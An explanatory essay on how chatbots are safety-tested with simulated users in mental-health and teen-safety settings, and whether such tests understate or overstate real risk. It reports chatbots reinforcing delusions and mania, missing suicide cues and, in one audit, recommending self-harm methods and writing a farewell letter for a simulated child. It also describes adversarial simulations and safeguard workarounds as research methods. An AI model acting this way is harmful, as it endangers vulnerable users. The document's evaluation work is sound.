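# Do Safety Tests with Simulated Users Understate or Overstate Real-World Risk?

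## How a chatbot is tested with simulated users and what the score measures

A simulated-user test is a safety test in which one language model plays a person and talks to the chatbot, often for many turns (a turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply). Another model, or a clinician, then grades what the chatbot wrote. Developers and academic groups use these tests mostly for rare conversations that can go badly, with someone who is thinking about suicide, losing touch with reality or coming to rely on the chatbot for company. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) defines user simulation as creating an agent that can simulate the actions a specific user may take when attempting a specific task on a specific system. The practice is older than today's chatbots, but earlier simulators mostly predicted clicks and ratings. Language models made it possible to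 simulate open conversation.

Researchers disagree about how to read the results of these tests. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots. They describe the failures they found as a risk floor, because 30 user profiles cannot cover the variety of real patients. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, reports a similar kind of test but warns that the conversations were made difficult on purpose and that the error rates are not representative of average traffic. Both statements can be true because they concern different quantities.

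### Why researchers simulate users

It would be wrong to have a suicidal person talk to an untested chatbot to find out whether it harms them. Weilnhammer and colleagues call some experiments of this kind unethical or infeasible with real people, and *MHSafeEval* (2026), another test of chatbots in mental-health conversations, gives the same reason for using simulated users.

Testers could use transcripts of real conversations instead, but these are private, and outside researchers rarely see them. Relevant conversations are also uncommon. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would include about five. With a simulator, testers can generate as many such conversations as they want, and can do so before the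 chatbot is released. Simulation is also cheap. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) put the cost of testing one provider's chatbot at around $220. Testers can also run the same personas against later models, and Balog and Zhai count this repeatability among the main attractions of simulation.

### One test from start to finish

VERA-MH tests how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Clinicians and engineers, most of them at the mental-health company Spring Health, designed it.

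The test begins with a persona, a written description that the simulated user follows. Belli and colleagues prepared 100 of them. Clinicians decided how many would be at each level of suicide risk: 30 high, 30 medium, 30 low, and 10 with no risk as a control group. Within each level, the team randomly assigned the other traits, including age, money troubles, isolation, past suicidal thoughts and readiness to disclose. Language models drafted biographical details and opening phrases, and clinicians checked the finished list. To give an invented example, a persona might describe Marta, who is 41, lives alone, has just lost her job, is at medium risk and is slow to say what is wrong.

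A fresh copy of a language model then receives Marta's description and instructions to write as she would. Making its messages look natural takes some work. In early versions of VERA-MH, the simulated users wrote grammatical messages several paragraphs long, thanked the chatbot profusely and sometimes noted their own state of mind between asterisks. The team added instructions on style and told the simulated users to end the conversation once the chatbot seemed to have nothing more to offer.

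Marta begins by asking how to get some sleep, because she has been awake most nights since she lost her job. The chatbot being tested suggests less caffeine and no screens after ten. She replies that it hardly matters, since nobody would notice if she didn't get up. A careful chatbot would ask her directly whether she is thinking about ending her life. This one tells her that she sounds worn out and suggests a morning routine. Marta agrees that a routine would probably help, and a few messages later she says goodnight.

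Tests differ in when they end a conversation. VERA-MH stops after 30 turns, or earlier if the simulated user breaks off, which many do in apparent frustration. Weilnhammer and colleagues allow ten turns and stop sooner if the model playing the user judges that the chatbot has failed. A ten-turn test misses any failure that would only appear later. Stopping at an apparent failure could also distort the scores, so the researchers continued the shortened conversations to the full ten turns and found a negligible difference.

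The transcript then goes to the judge, which in VERA-MH is another language model. It works through a flow chart of up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, starting with the most serious faults. The questions cover five areas: whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about that risk, guided the user to human help, responded supportively, and kept to the limits of what an AI should do. The judge grades each area as best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, or high potential for harm, or marks it as not relevant. Marta's conversation would get a poor grade in the first area because the chatbot passed over the remark that suggested risk. Clinicians who graded the same transcripts agreed with each other at 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and the judge agreed with clinicians at least as well.

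To score a chatbot, Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations for each persona, 200 in all. For each area, they exclude the conversations where it was not relevant and report what share of the rest earned each grade. This produces a table of twenty numbers with no overall score.

Other tests use different units, which affects what their scores mean. *HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a framework for testing AI agents that can use tools, reports the share of conversations in which anything risky occurred. Weilnhammer and colleagues grade each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions of mental-health risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) counts single messages and reports that 93.7% of the model's messages in simulated self-harm conversations were safe, which leaves 6.3% unsafe. If each conversation held ten replies, those unsafe messages could all fall in about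 6% of the conversations or be spread, one per conversation, across 63% of them.

### Who writes the user's messages

Discussions of chatbot testing often conflate four ways of producing the user's side of the conversation. A failure rate measured with one does not apply to the others.

Marta is a persona played by a language model, which is instructed only to behave as she would. If the chatbot fails, it is responding to ordinary behaviour for a person like her, or at least to a language model's version of it. The weak point is how realistically the model plays her, and Belli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled what simulated conversations should resemble. Transcripts of talk therapy, for instance, are a poor standard because people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

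Researchers can also instruct a simulated user to provoke a failure. Weilnhammer and colleagues paired five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky plan. They told the model playing the user to stay in character while planning messages likely to draw an unsafe reply. They forbade direct requests for step-by-step instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, so that a failure could not come from simply asking for forbidden material. When psychologically healthy simulated users pursued the same six aims, the chatbots' replies were significantly less concerning, so the aims alone do not account for the failures. The researchers built the profiles to stress-test chatbots and state that they do not reproduce the full range of real patients. OpenAI also presents its own tests of this kind as stress tests, calling them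 "adversarial user simulations".

A simulated user's hostile intent can come from the character it plays or from the tester. In the scenarios that Zhou and colleagues wrote, some simulated users are benign and others want to exploit the AI agent, which isn't told the user's goal and must infer it from the conversation. These malicious characters represent a kind of person who exists, unlike a depressed character instructed to make the chatbot fail.

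Human testers posed as users before language models could, and they still do. In the adversarial form, usually called red teaming, testers try by any conversational means to get a chatbot to break its safety policy, and they can change tactics as the conversation unfolds. But the work is slow and hard to standardise, and a person playing Marta is only imitating her, just as a language model is. Weilnhammer and colleagues add that testers may settle into stereotyped tactics that reveal little about real conversations. Belli and colleagues considered using human testers but decided against it, partly because of cost and scale and partly because pretending to be a user raises ethical questions of its own.

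Replay uses real conversations instead of a simulated user. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The team takes ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and has a new model write the next reply. Graders then check that reply for about 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way across four releases.

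The user's messages are real, but the user wrote them to an older model. The replay also ends after a single reply, so it cannot show how the user would have answered the new model or how the conversation would have developed over the next hour. In preliminary experiments, though, Williams and colleagues found that simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. The method also misses very rare failures, since one that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Only developers have access to the best conversations for replay. When the team instead replayed WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the predictions were still informative but noticeably weaker.

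### Group failure rate, population failure rate and harm

A claim that a test understates or overstates "the risk" could be about any of three things. The group failure rate is the share of conversations with one kind of user, such as people in Marta's position, in which the chatbot behaves unsafely. The population failure rate is the share of all real conversations in which the chatbot behaves unsafely, including the millions about recipes and spreadsheets. Harm is what happens to a person because of the unsafe behavior.

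A model can fail far more often on a hard test than in ordinary traffic. OpenAI reported that 17.8% of GPT-5.5's replies to a set of deliberately challenging prompts broke its harassment policy. Using replay, it estimated that about 0.056% of turns in ordinary traffic would do so, a rate some 300 times lower. The 17.8% is not quite a group failure rate, because OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models were handling poorly, and those cases do not correspond to any recognisable group of people. The 0.056% is an estimate of the population failure rate for the model without the product's other safeguards. After release, a developer can also measure the population failure rate on live traffic, as OpenAI began to do in 2025 for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

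No simulated-user test can measure actual harm, because there is no real person in the conversation to be harmed. A judge who marks a reply as having high potential for harm is giving an informed opinion about a piece of text. The same bad reply can leave one reader unaffected and push another closer to danger. Belli and colleagues also point out that a reply that is safe on its own can become harmful when the chatbot gives it repeatedly.

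A simple formula connects the group failure rate to the population failure rate:

R = Σ (s × f)

R is the population failure rate. The sign Σ means "add up over all groups of users", where every conversation belongs to exactly one group. For each group, s is the share of all real conversations that come from that group, and f is the group failure rate. A group can therefore contribute little to R although the chatbot fails its members often, simply because there are few of them. (A later section works numbers through the formula.)

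Averaging a test's results over its personas is the same sum, with the tester's shares in place of the real ones. In VERA-MH, 90 of the 100 personas have some risk of suicide. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The two figures use different definitions of risk, and OpenAI's is a share of users, while s is a share of conversations. Adjusting for these differences would still leave the figures far apart.

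One test can err in both directions at once. Suppose the simulated Marta reveals in her second message what a real woman in her position would have kept back for weeks. This makes the chatbot's task easier, so the measured f for her group is too low. But people like Marta make up most of the test and only a small fraction of real traffic, so the overall percentage is far too high as an estimate of R. The errors can also be reversed. A simulated user instructed to provoke failure may push the measured f above its true value, while groups that the test leaves out, such as people who write in languages other than English, add nothing to the sum and lower the estimate of R. The floor that Weilnhammer and colleagues describe is mainly a claim about f for the vulnerable users they simulated, while OpenAI's warning is about R.

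A score's usefulness depends on which of these quantities the reader needs, and the rest of the debate is about three possible uses. A stress test puts a chatbot under deliberately hard conditions to find out whether and how it fails. A screening tool is a test that takes few resources and is used to decide which models or behaviours need closer examination. A representative sample is a set of conversations that matches real use closely enough to estimate how often something happens. VERA-MH, with its chosen mix of personas, could serve as a stress test or a screening tool. Of the four methods, only replay is meant to supply a representative sample.

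## The case that simulated-user tests understate risk

The argument for treating observed failures as a floor has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Simulated users are easier for a chatbot to handle than real people are.
2. An easier user draws out less unsafe behaviour.
3. A limited set of personas misses many of the situations that real people bring to a chatbot.
4. The failures that testers observe are therefore a floor, and the true risk is at least that high.

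Researchers rarely set out the whole argument, and each part can hold without the rest. If simulated users are easier for the chatbot to handle than real ones, a test will understate how often it fails the kinds of people being simulated. Even if every simulated user were perfectly lifelike, a test with a limited set of personas could still miss failures that affect kinds of people nobody simulated.

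### Why a simulated user might be too easy

The simulated Marta hinted that nobody would notice if she didn't get up, and when the chatbot suggested a morning routine, she agreed that it would probably help. A real woman in her position might have snapped at the suggestion, or gone quiet and come back at three in the morning in a worse state. Either reaction would have given the chatbot another chance to respond badly, but the simulated Marta's agreement ended the subject after one mistake.

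The complaint that simulated users are too cooperative is common enough to appear in the title of *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), a paper on more realistic test users for AI agents that do jobs such as customer support. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) compared simulated users with what is known about people's habits online, and found that the simulated users often applied security advice too strictly or behaved in other idealised ways. For instance, real people tend to disclose more about themselves when they have explicit control over their information, but some versions of the simulated users disclosed less. Privacy choices are very different from a conversation about suicide, so this supports the premise only by analogy. A later section weighs better evidence from direct measurements of over-cooperation and a trial of chatbots'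 medical advice.

### What a limited set of personas leaves out

Researchers who build these tests mostly accept that their personas leave people out. The scenarios in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots treat adolescents, come from clinicians with patients in 13 US states, so the test omits any way of using chatbots that these clinicians have not come across in practice. The 30 personas in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a test with delusional and distressed users, draw on 40 documented cases, but the researchers acknowledge that the personas still miss the cultural, linguistic and demographic variety of the people who turn to chatbots for support.

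Tests also leave out long conversations, so if unsafe behaviour builds up slowly, they catch only the start of it. *Lost in Delusion* limits conversations to 16 turns, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbots' replies to delusional users, limits them to 20. Both teams note that real exchanges can be much longer. A reviewer of the article by Weilnhammer and colleagues pointed out that people in recent tragedies had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot.

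None of these teams measured how many failures their tests miss. They give good reasons to expect that the tests miss some, but little basis for estimating how many.

### SIM-VAIL

The clearest statement of the floor argument comes from the 810-conversation audit described in the previous section. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) first circulated it as *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, and they call the method SIM-VAIL. The loops are exchanges in which replies that would comfort most people reinforce one person's illness. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) might ask whether touching a door handle has contaminated them. The chatbot tells them they are safe, the relief wears off, and they ask again. The repeated reassurance keeps the compulsion going. In slides presenting the work under the same title, Weilnhammer argues that existing evaluations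 "miss most of the risk space" because they rely on single messages or on a small number of human testers.

The five vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment (a strong fear of being abandoned). The six aims ("intents") were to get the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve a risky action, give reassurance that made it easier to avoid something, become a close companion, agree that symptoms were nothing to worry about, and treat an extreme state of mind as admirable. Each of the 30 profiles talked to each of the nine chatbots three times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all the users, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the conversations. The main measure scored concerning behaviour from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful).

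Concerning behaviour appeared with almost every kind of user. Psychosis and mania drew the worst replies on average and OCD the least bad, but replies also depended on what the user wanted and which chatbot answered. Users with OCD generally received fairly safe replies unless they wanted to depend on the chatbot emotionally or wanted help with a risky action. Grok 3 and Grok 4 did much worse with manic users than with others, a difference the other chatbots did not show to the same degree. This strengthens the premise about missing personas, because if a chatbot's behaviour with one combination of condition and aim cannot be predicted from its behaviour with others, an untested combination may produce an unexpected failure. Weilnhammer and colleagues call such cases "islands of concern" and expect to find them where psychiatric risk coincides with unusual language or an underrepresented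 social group.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models did significantly better than older ones, except for the Grok models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested in conversations with a copy of itself, which might have affected its score. It was also the newest of the nine models, released in September 2025, so any lower bound on risk from this study applies to models that their developers have since replaced.

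Replies tended to become more concerning as conversations went on, especially with manic and psychotic users. The team sorted the conversations into four patterns: risk stayed low throughout, climbed gradually, rose early and stayed high, or rose and then fell. A test of only the first reply would have missed many of the failures.

#### Healthy users and rewritten messages

The first of the team's three further checks, the comparison with healthy users, used 18 conversations per chatbot. These users wanted approval for everyday things such as putting off a difficult email or quitting a job on impulse.

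For the second check, the team took 518 conversations in which a chatbot had given a reply with a score of 7 or more, and changed one message in each. In one experiment, they rewrote the user's message just before that reply. The new message kept the user's voice but was less certain of the harmful idea and more open to slowing down or getting help. The chatbot then generated fresh answers to both versions, and its answers to the gentler one were consistently and significantly less concerning. Because both answers were fresh, the improvement cannot be due to the chatbot simply doing better on a second try.

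The chatbot behaved better with the gentler user, which resembles the over-cooperative simulated user that critics worry about. This experimental result supports the premise that an easier user draws out less unsafe behaviour.

In the other experiment, the team replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was about 0.7 points less concerning on the ten-point scale than in the unchanged version, and five turns after the replacement the difference was still about 0.4 points. One bad reply therefore makes later ones somewhat more likely, as the idea of a loop implies. But the effect is modest, and the simulated user had the same instructions to press its case in both versions.

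#### What the clinicians rated

For the third check, 27 doctors from the UK and the US rated the realism of the user messages and the safety of the chatbot's replies in 375 exchanges, each with one user message and one reply. The messages averaged 4.15 out of 5 for realism, and 80% of the ratings were "broadly plausible" or "reads as genuine". The doctors' safety ratings correlated with the automated grades at 0.49. Ratings from two doctors on the same exchange correlated at only 0.41, so the automated judge matched a doctor about as well as another doctor would. Both correlations are moderate, and they suggest that doctors often disagree about what counts as a concerning reply.

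The realism ratings are weaker evidence than they look. The doctors knew that an AI had written the user's messages, and they saw only single exchanges, so they could not tell whether ten messages in a row sounded like one person. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. The doctors rated whether they could imagine a real person saying such a thing to a chatbot, so a rare message could easily be rated realistic.

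Matthew Nour, the senior author, lists Microsoft AI among his affiliations, and the team collected the doctors' ratings as part of Microsoft's product development. Microsoft sells a chatbot, Copilot, and the nine models came from other companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta), so the comparisons between companies call for some care. The Microsoft connection matters less for the floor argument, and the team has released the transcripts and scores so that others can check them.

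### A floor on kinds and a floor on frequency

Weilnhammer and colleagues already wrote in their preprint that no simulation could capture the full diversity of human behaviour, and that their results were evidence of a "non-trivial safety floor". One reviewer then objected that symptoms show up differently in text depending on a person's gender, ethnicity and education, and another objected to the short conversations. In response, the team added a passage that conceded both points and concluded that the results reveal a "clinically meaningful risk floor".

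Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore base their claim that the results are a lower bound on the situations that the test leaves out. They do not argue that their simulated users were easier to handle than real people, which would be hard to argue because the simulated users were told to provoke failure. In their reply to the reviewers, they describe the simulated user as "optimized to keep pressing toward the intent".

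Whether the inference works depends on what the floor applies to, the kinds of failure or their frequency. A floor on kinds means that a chatbot has at least the types of failure found in the test, and perhaps others that went undetected. A floor on frequency means that the chatbot fails at least as often as it did in the test.

Simulated-user tests leave out some personas, which is a reason to treat the kinds of failure they find as a minimum. If a chatbot praises a manic user's plan to stop sleeping, testing another thousand personas may reveal other kinds of failure but won't remove that one from the list.

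A failure rate is an average, so testing more groups of users can raise or lower it. Suppose vulnerable users fall into 100 equally large groups. A tester simulates 30 of them and finds that the chatbot fails in 40% of conversations. If it fails in 60% of conversations with the other 70 groups, the rate for all vulnerable users is 54%, and the test understated it. If it fails in only 10% of those conversations, the overall rate is 19%, less than half of what the test found. The tester cannot tell which is true just from knowing that 70 groups are missing.

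A test that omits some groups can still give a lower bound on the population failure rate, R, if the tester counts those groups as having no failures. Each term in the previous section's sum, s × f, is zero or more, so the terms for the simulated groups cannot add up to more than R. But the tester needs to know each simulated group's share of real conversations. The measured failure rates must also be no higher than the real ones, which is doubtful when the simulated users are instructed to provoke failure.

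#### How much the pressing matters

In at least 518 of the 810 SIM-VAIL conversations (64%), the chatbot gave a reply that scored 7 or more. This doesn't show how often these chatbots respond that badly to real people with the same conditions. People with depression also ask chatbots for recipes, and many who do talk about their illness are not looking for agreement that things are hopeless. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warned in its announcement of the study that the results are not estimates of how often concerning interactions occur in ordinary use.

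The rule that ended a conversation at an apparent failure made the chatbots look slightly safer. When the team continued 766 conversations that had ended early, the average score for concerning behaviour rose by 0.23 points, or 5.4%.

The instruction to press the chatbots is harder to dismiss, but Weilnhammer and colleagues have a reasonable reply. The simulated users could not ask directly for dangerous instructions, so the chatbots did not fail by answering plainly forbidden requests. The simulated healthy users had the same intents and also tried to win the chatbot's agreement, yet their conversations scored significantly lower, so pressing was evidently not enough by itself to produce the high scores. Real people also press chatbots. A person with a paranoid belief may look for confirmation of it day after day, much longer than a ten-turn simulation lasts.

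This reply is convincing about the kinds of failure that occur, because it shows that the vulnerability contributed to the result and that the failures were not simply an artefact of a pushy tester. It is less convincing about how often they occur. The healthy users pressed on milder subjects, such as postponing an email, where a chatbot's encouragement does little harm, so their scores would probably have been lower in any case. More importantly, both groups were told to press, so the comparison can't show how much the pressing raised the failure rate. To measure that, the team would have had to run the same vulnerable users without the instruction to press.

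The experiment with rewritten user messages comes closest to that comparison, and its result is evidence against treating the test's failure rate as a minimum for real use. The chatbot behaved better when the same vulnerable user pressed less. If real users press less on average than simulated users, the failure rate among real users will be lower than in the test. If they press more, or continue for much longer, it could be higher. SIM-VAIL has no data on how hard real users press.

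#### What a floor on kinds depends on

Simulated-user tests can establish a minimum set of the kinds of failure that could occur in real use only if three conditions hold. It must be plausible that a real person would have the conversation, the reply must be unsafe in fact as well as in the judge's opinion, and the product people use must behave like the tested model. The doctors' ratings support the first condition reasonably well and the second less well, although anyone who doubts a particular failure can read the transcript. The third condition is less certain because the team tested the models without the safeguards and memory that companies add to their products.

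The case would also be stronger if the same failures were seen outside simulation. *SimAI* (2026) put 42 simulated vulnerable users through long conversations with three chatbots and found clear differences in risk between the chatbots. It left open whether such findings hold when experts play the user or in real conversations. Even if simulated tests establish a minimum failure rate, they don't establish a minimum level of harm. *Lost in Delusion* notes that only a study of real people under clinical oversight could show whether a chatbot's replies make psychosis worse.

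*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* similarly concludes that simulated users may be believable enough to suggest ways a system could fail, but finds current methods too inaccurate to estimate how many people will do something.

A test's failure rate is more plausibly a lower bound on the real-world rate when the simulated user isn't told to make the chatbot fail, as in VERA-MH. If the simulated Marta is easier to handle than real people like her, the chatbot will fail with them at least as often as it does with her. That conclusion needs evidence that she is easier to handle and that her agreeableness hides failures more often than it causes them, since an agreeable user may also go along with a bad suggestion that a real person would have rejected.

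## The case that simulated-user tests overstate risk

Critics argue that four features of these tests make failure look more common than it is. Testers choose simulated users who are likely to draw out a failure. Scripts escalate whatever the chatbot replies. Testers try many times and report the worst result. Language models playing users exaggerate the traits in their instructions. A test can have one of these features without the others, and they do not all distort the same measurement.

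### Hard cases, fixed scripts and repeated attempts

Testers choose personas because something might go wrong, so they leave out users with ordinary requests, such as a lasagne recipe. This makes the test's average far too high as an estimate of the population failure rate, R. It doesn't distort the group failure rate, as long as each persona represents a recognisable group.

Testers can also select hard cases within a group. Testers simulating a depressed person will tend to choose the person's worst evenings with the chatbot. The resulting rate may be right for depressed people in crisis but much too high for depressed people in general, so the size of the error depends partly on how the testers label the group.

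Escalating scripts raise the group failure rate itself. Suppose a simulated user, Marta, is scripted to ask about sleep in turn 1, hint that nobody would miss her in turn 4 and talk about ending her life in turn 8. If the chatbot asks the right question in turn 4, a real woman might call her sister and log off. The scripted Marta continues to turn 8 regardless, so the chatbot gets another chance to fail, one that its good reply should have removed.

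Escalation makes some tests easier, though. A user who keeps asking for something dangerous makes the chatbot more likely to fail a test of whether it refuses, but a test of whether it notices that someone is in danger gets easier as the user states the danger more plainly. A chatbot that misses the plain statement would probably do worse with people who only hint.

A rare failure becomes likely if a tester tries often enough. If a chatbot gives a bad answer with probability p, the chance of at least one bad answer in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 2% failure rate and 50 attempts, that chance is about 64%. If the tester then publishes only the bad answer, the report is accurate, but readers may assume the chatbot usually behaves that way. Retrying raises the share of topics or personas on which the chatbot "fails" at least once, but it doesn't change the failure rate per attempt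 if the tester counts all 50. Some retrying is also realistic, since a teenager who gets a refusal may well rephrase the request.

### RealUserSim and exaggerated characters

A language model told to play an angry customer may act angrier than any real customer would. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) at the software company Salesforce call this "directive amplification" and tried to measure it in customer service experiments.

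They began with WildChat, the public collection of chats that Williams and colleagues also used for replay. For each of 7,275 people in it, GPT-4o wrote a profile based on the person's conversations. Each profile contains up to 15 instructions about how the person writes, such as showing hesitation with "hmm" or "ahh", along with examples from their messages. The examples show the simulator how strong each habit is, because instructions alone could lead it to exaggerate.

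To check the profiles, Zhu and colleagues simulated the users in 600 real conversations and had GPT-4o compare each simulation with the original on five aspects, such as temperament, writing style and pacing. Simulated users who knew only the goal of the conversation matched the real person in 24.2% of comparisons. Adding the profile raised this to 45.3%, so even simulated users modelled on real people failed to match them in most comparisons. In medical and health conversations, the match rate rose from 19.2% to 39.4%.

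The evidence of exaggeration comes from τ-bench, a standard test in which an AI agent handles airline and retail requests from a simulated customer. Many of its task descriptions include directions about the customer's mood. Six language models each played the customer. When told "You are extremely distraught", Llama 3-70b wrote sobs and choked-back tears between asterisks, while GPT-4o simply wrote that it was really upset. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with the mood directions and 514 without them. Early versions of VERA-MH, which is not a customer-service test, had the same problem with asterisks.

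Zhu and colleagues then compared how often the agent, GPT-4.1 throughout, failed at its task with three kinds of customer. These are averages over the six simulators:

| Simulated customer | Retail tasks failed | Airline tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| With hand-written directions | 38.6% | 51.3% |
| With the directions removed | 31.6% | 51.7% |
| With a real person's profile instead | 35.1% | 54.9% |

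If the profiles are the best available stand-in for real customers, the retail results support the overstatement argument, because the hand-written directions produced the most failures. They also support the opposing argument, because the plain, cooperative customer produced too few. In the airline tasks, both older methods produced fewer failures than the profiles did. However, the gaps are only three or four percentage points, and just assigning different profiles to the tasks moved a single simulator's result by six to eight points on average.

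The choice of simulator made a larger difference. In the retail tasks, removing the directions cut failures by 16.7 points when GPT-4o played the customer and by 1.8 points when GPT-5 did. Yet GPT-4o overacted the least of the models that Zhu and colleagues examined. Much of the extra difficulty may therefore have come from the behavior specified in the directions, such as insisting or refusing, rather than from overacting.

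Nobody in these experiments was suicidal or psychotic, so the results cannot show how much exaggeration changes a mental-health score. They do give reason to be cautious about any test that uses a single simulator. One model played all 30 vulnerable users in SIM-VAIL, and another might have portrayed mania differently and drawn different replies. Exaggeration distorts the group failure rate, but the direction is hard to tell because exaggerated mania may be harder for a chatbot to handle than real mania, or easier to recognise.

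### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

The same objections apply to tests in which people play the user. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts that ChatGPT identifies as belonging to 13- to 17-year-olds. They include alerts to parents, a less friend-like manner and tools that steer students away from ready-made homework answers. The nonprofit Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts earlier that summer, and it repeated the tests after the launch. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them from before the launch, and rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk".

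Robbie Torney, who heads the assessments at Common Sense Media, explains in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that staff and child-safety experts there play the teenagers themselves instead of using a language model. They hold the conversations on accounts they have set up for a particular age. Torney chose this over scripting a synthetic persona because it tests the product that a teenager would open. He accepts that a researcher with a test account still isn't a teenager who uses the product in daily life.

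Much of the audit used fixed prompts, including 390 on mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided beforehand that 201 of those 390 called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named kind of professional or a general medical service. ChatGPT supplied one in 77% of those 201 cases before the launch and 74% after it. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Using the same prompts in both periods makes the comparison fairer, although OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model in between.

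In a separate experiment, the testers tried to trigger a parental alert. They set up more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and divided them among four personas aged 13 to 17. One persona was suicidal, one was harming herself and two had eating disorders. Each had a backstory, opening messages and instructions for revealing more as the conversation went on. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent account received an alert.

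These personas were hard cases and followed an escalating script, as critics complain, but neither feature can explain the missing alerts. The testers disclosed the danger explicitly within the first few exchanges and kept doing so, which should have made it easier to detect.

### OpenAI's objections

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*, that the company did not believe Common Sense's testing "accurately reflects how ChatGPT's teen safeguards work in practice". OpenAI's main complaint was that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take several hours, and that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts were linked. Another spokesperson said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that the researchers "didn't wait long enough to activate the linked accounts". OpenAI told Tech Times UK,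 in *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), that the delay lets it confirm the parent's identity, and that it has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once the accounts are linked.

Common Sense Media checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. The longer-linked accounts had received no alerts either, so it stood by its conclusion. How strong that answer is depends on how many there were, and its note on the matter gives no count. If 13 accounts had been ready and none produced an alert, it would be hard to believe that the system catches more than about one such conversation in five. If only three had been ready, the same silence would be compatible with a system that catches six in ten. (Both figures are the upper ends of 95% confidence ranges, and treat the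 accounts as independent.)

The linking delay also weakens another of the audit's conclusions. Over weeks of wider testing, the testers received four alerts, all on accounts with a long record of sensitive conversations. Common Sense Media inferred that alerts depend more on an account's accumulated history than on the severity of any one message. But accounts in use for weeks had also been linked for weeks, so the pattern fits OpenAI's explanation too, though that explanation doesn't cover the longer-linked accounts that produced no alerts.

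Others reported these alerts in a way that made the failure look larger. Tech Times UK put two alerts "across 450 prompts" in its headline, from which readers might calculate a failure rate above 99%. The psychiatrists had judged that 199 of those prompts did not warrant a crisis resource, and a sensible system would not email a parent after every message that did. It matters more whether an alert arrives after a dangerous conversation, and how soon. The two alerts before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch came within an hour.

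OpenAI said that its larger-scale data showed an increase in the hotline resources displayed to under-18 users over the period, while the audit found that crisis referrals fell from 33% to 23%. Both can be true, because the audit's figures average over topics that moved in opposite directions. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression, but rose from 4% to 58% on prompts about drugs and other substances. If, hypothetically, 70% of real teenagers' conversations in need of a hotline were about substances and 30% about depression, the overall rate would have risen from about 22% to about 42%, with the chatbot behaving exactly as it did in the test. A fixed set of prompts therefore cannot establish even the direction of change in ordinary use. OpenAI's figure, however, does not address the decline in referrals on depression prompts.

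In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) reports for Common Sense Media that testers posing as young adolescents on accounts registered to adults sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days. ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version, even when they gave their age as 13. OpenAI replied that its age prediction deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, with some extra protection in the meantime. The test therefore ended before those two weeks were up. It does show that the switch can take more than a week, which Fowler argues is already a long time for a child to go without the protections.

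### Safety Not Found

In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online harm, published *Safety Not Found*, a harsher assessment of ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), 41% of the chatbot's responses to simulated children were harmful, and simple techniques for bypassing its safeguards raised the figure to 82%. ChatGPT recommended methods of self-harm and wrote a farewell letter for a simulated 13-year-old. CCDH also found that it failed to notify parents in almost all cases.

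The 82% rate applies to children who want forbidden material and know how to reword a request, while the 41% rate applies to those who don't use the workarounds. If a tenth of the children who raised these subjects used them, the combined rate would be about 45%, provided that CCDH's prompts were otherwise typical of what such children write. The strongest reason to think the test overstates risk is that the prompts may not have been typical, since a prompt about self-harm or poisons can be anything from a worried question to a demand for instructions. Newsroom America's summary does not include the number of prompts or how CCDH chose them.

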